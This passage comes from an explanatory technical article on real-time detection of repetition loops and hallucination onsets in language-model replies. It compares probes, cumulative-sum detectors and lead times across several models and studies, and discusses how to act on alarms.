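| Probe | 0.999 | 66% | 59% | 26% |

The token-limit rule raises an alarm only when a response reaches 4,096 tokens. Almost every response that long is a loop, so the rule classifies responses nearly perfectly, but it never raises the alarm before the loop begins.

Even random scores reach an AUROC of 0.890, because a longer response has more chances of a high score. The highest of 4,096 random scores exceeds the highest of 500 with probability 4,096/4,596, or 0.89.

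The probe's first alarm typically came 172 tokens before the loop began on Apertus and 137 tokens before it began on Llama. On Mistral, the alarm usually came after the loop had begun, so the probe is more useful there for detecting loops than for predicting them.

An early alarm could still easily be wrong. The next table applies the probe's results on Apertus to 10,000 replies, of which 320 would loop.

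| False-alarm budget | Loops with an early warning | False alarms | Share of these alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 134 | 136 | 50% |
| 5% | 211 | 542 | 28% |
| 10% | 240 | 1,036 | 19% |

Going from a 1% budget to a 10% budget gives warning of about 100 more loops at the cost of 900 more false alarms.

On the two sources kept for the separate test, competitive programming and medical reasoning, the early-warning rate fell to 0.20 for Llama and 0.12 for Mistral. Random alarms would have reached 0.14 for Llama and 0.20 for Mistral, so Mistral's probe did worse than chance.

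Part of this drop may come from the threshold, which was in effect much stricter than intended on the new sources. Only 0.3% of normal responses there raised an alarm, although the false-alarm budget allowed 5%. With a 1% budget on the familiar sources, the early-warning rates were similarly low, at 0.18 for Llama and 0.08 for Mistral. Recalibrating on normal responses from the new sources might therefore recover some of the warnings but also cause more false alarms.

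### Why repetition and confidence come too late

The onset of a loop is the first token of the repeated phrase's first occurrence. When the chatbot first writes "and will arrive on Thursday", it has not repeated anything yet, so a rule that counts repeated phrases cannot detect the loop. The model's confidence also rises only after the onset, when the model starts to copy the phrase.

Some repetition rules flag text before a loop begins, but mostly because the whole response is repetitive. On Mistral, the n-gram rule flagged 19% of the last 256 tokens before the loop and 19% of earlier tokens, so its alarms did not become more common as the loop approached.

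Lead times also depend on where researchers place the onset. Placing it at the second copy would make every alarm seem to come earlier. Duan and colleagues measured the lead of their cumulative-sum detector from the start of visible repetition, so their warnings of more than 1,000 tokens are not comparable with the 172 tokens on Apertus.

### What adaptation adds, and the problem of length

De Negri and colleagues also trained probes with *low-rank adapters*, which Obeso and colleagues' LoRA probes use. The adapters must not change the model that writes the reply, so the text has to go through a second, adapted copy of the layers, which takes extra computation.

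At the same layer, adaptation raised warning coverage from 19% to 52% on Apertus, from 9% to 49% on Llama and from 3% to 15% on Mistral. The early-warning rate rose much less, from 66% to 70% on Apertus, from 59% to 66% on Llama and from 26% to 31% on Mistral. A response counts as warned after one early alarm, so further flags in the same response do not raise the rate.

Many of the extra flags came long before the onset. On Apertus, the share of flagged tokens more than 256 tokens before the onset rose from 6% to 35%. The adapted probe may detect early that a response is likely to loop, but it may also respond partly to length.

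Suppose 30 of 1,000 replies loop until the length limit, and 50 of the 970 normal ones are still running at token 800. A new reply has a 3% chance of looping, but one that reaches token 800 has a 38% chance (30 of 80). A probe that measured only the position in the text would therefore give some correct warnings.

On Llama, the adapted probe flagged long normal responses about as often as it flagged looping responses well before the looping began, so length may explain part of its signal. On Apertus, it flagged looping responses more often than normal ones at any of the first 2,048 positions, which is better evidence of a real early signal. A fair test would compare looping and normal responses that are still being generated at the same token position.

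### How fast can a detector react to a false statement?

A detector that cannot warn of a failure can still react quickly once it begins. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) used the labelled model replies in RAGTruth to calculate how quickly a detector could flag that a model has begun to write something false or unsupported.

The calculation uses a result from the statistics of change detection:

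average delay ≥ ln γ / D

Here γ is the average number of normal tokens between false alarms. D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures the average evidence from each token in a false passage that a change has occurred. Itkin estimated D at 3.5 from 33 measurements per token, including the model's log-probabilities and signs of contradiction with the source. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the minimum delay is 4.6/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens.

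The bound is only a rough guide because it is an approximation for large γ and treats each token as independent evidence, although many of the measurements overlap from one token to the next. Estimating D differently gave a minimum of 1.6 tokens.

Itkin's own detector uses the same kind of cumulative sum as Duan and colleagues' loop detector, but takes its evidence from a recurrent network, which updates an internal state as it processes each token. If the network gives a token a probability p of being false, the sum changes by log [p / (1 − p)] − k, where k is halfway between the average log-odds for normal and false tokens. The table compares this detector with two that evaluate each token separately, all at one false alarm per 100 tokens.

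| | Onsets caught | Average delay when caught |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 31% | 30.8 tokens |
| Decision trees | 40% | 17.9 tokens |
| Recurrent network with cumulative sum | 24% | 11.5 tokens |

False passages in the data last about 11 tokens on average, so even the fastest detector often reacts only when the passage is ending. The delays also exclude onsets that a detector missed. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay equal to the number of tokens left in the reply, the average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens.

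An alarm before the onset also counts as a miss in this test, which probably explains why the recurrent detector caught more onsets (32%) under the tighter limit of one false alarm per 200 tokens. Even that rate is high for a chatbot. At one per 100, about 70% of normal 120-token replies would trigger at least one false alarm if the alarms were independent.

Decision trees judged individual tokens better than logistic regression did, which accounted for about 13 tokens of the 19-token reduction in delay. Adding up evidence over time accounted for another 4.5. The recurrent network's scores still carried only 0.78 units of evidence per token, compared with the estimated 3.5 in the measurements. By the same formula, that alone raises the minimum delay to 5.9 tokens. Itkin also added a comparison with five resampled replies, but it did not speed up detection.

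The signs of a false passage seem strongest at its start. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, found that entropy and similar measures had an AUROC of nearly 0.8 on the first false token but only slightly above 0.5 on later ones. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* reports that average entropy rose from 1.18 to 1.66 at the onset. Entropy is available before the software picks a token, so a system could pause before picking it. However, many correct tokens also have high entropy.

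False alarms are a serious problem because onsets are so rare. In Gupta and Buscaldi's test on SmolLM2, only 2.4% of tokens were onsets. A probe that scored each token separately had an AUROC of 0.90 but an AUPRC of 0.33. At the chosen threshold, it found 39% of the onsets, and 32% of its alarms were correct. Another detector raised the share of correct alarms to 54% but found only 23% of the onsets. It also used later tokens, so it could not have given an immediate alarm.

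*Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) reports a much shorter delay, about 1.2 tokens, for a detector that uses the model's internal activations. Its example is the sentence "The capital of France is Zurich", in which one wrong name makes the error clear at once. Such an error is probably easier to detect than the point where a long summary starts to depart from its source, so the result does not contradict Itkin's.

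### Failures without a clear beginning

Some failures have no obvious first token. Duan and colleagues observed that a reasoning model may repeat ideas in different words before it repeats a sentence. The onset therefore depends on whether one looks for repeated ideas or repeated text. Snel and Oh note that people's judgments of which words are hallucinated are also subjective.

A mistake in a chain of reasoning may also be temporary. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, labelled whether each step was itself wrong and whether the reasoning up to that point had gone wrong overall. For Llama 3.1 8B, 39% of steps were themselves wrong, but the reasoning had gone wrong overall at 59% of steps, because one mistake can affect many later steps.

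Suppose a model makes an arithmetic error in step 4 and corrects it in step 6. An alarm at step 4 correctly flags the error but is a false alarm about the final answer. In the examples Lu and colleagues examined, their detector's score for the overall reasoning rose quickly after an error but fell only after several correct steps. A user who wants to know whether the answer will be right may therefore need a score that can fall again, but PREWARN's early-warning rate depends only on the first alarm.

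In a conversation, the onset of a failure can be a whole turn. *DialFork* (2026) tests whether a detector can find the turn where a dialogue first departs from the intended procedure, for example when a support agent skips a required check. Its dialogues branch off at a known turn, so there is no dispute about where the fault began.

Other detectors estimate the risk of failure without predicting when it will happen. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) uses the hidden states of the prompt to estimate, before the model writes anything, how likely it is to answer wrongly. The estimate could help a shop decide which questions to send to a person, but it can't show which part of a reply to check.

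The start of a reply can also give warning of a wrong answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass each token through the same layers several times. A probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's token confidence. A language model trained to read the same 48 tokens did about as well, so the text itself contained much of the warning.

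### What to do when the alarm goes off

The simplest way to act on a warning is to stop the reply. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained a monitor for harmful text that read only the first 18% of a reply on average and was about as accurate as one that read the whole reply. However, as De Negri and colleagues point out, this does not show whether the harmful part had already begun by then. Where a missed failure would be worse than a false alarm, PREWARN can limit the share of missed failures instead of the share of false alarms.

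Stopping a loop saves computation even if the alarm comes after the loop begins. A typical loop on Apertus began around token 820 and ran to token 4,096. An alarm from the probe 172 tokens before the onset would save about 3,450 tokens. The rule that counts repeats of a single n-gram typically reacts 187 tokens after the onset, which would save about 3,090. Early warning matters more when the first few faulty words can do harm, for example by giving the wrong dose of a medicine.

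Another option is to go back to an earlier point in the reply and sample again. If the alarm was false, this discards part of a good reply and makes the customer wait. With sampling turned off, the model will usually write the same text again, so the software also has to change something, such as the temperature or the instructions. Xie and colleagues cut the text and add a prompt to regenerate, but only after a loop has started. De Negri and colleagues have not yet tested whether acting on an early warning prevents the loop.

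A short delay before displaying the text can make a fast detector nearly as useful as an early warning. If the software holds back the latest 20 tokens, an alarm 12 tokens after the onset still comes before the customer sees the fault. At 50 tokens per second, this delays the text by 0.4 seconds. Holding back the whole reply would also let a person review it, but that is practical only when few replies raise an alarm and the customer can wait.

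Stopping replies also makes it harder to measure the detector's accuracy, because nobody can see whether a stopped reply would have failed. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* recommends tracking false interruptions, the overhead of restarts and the quality users see. Where a failure would do little harm, a developer can let a small random share of flagged replies continue and count how many fail.
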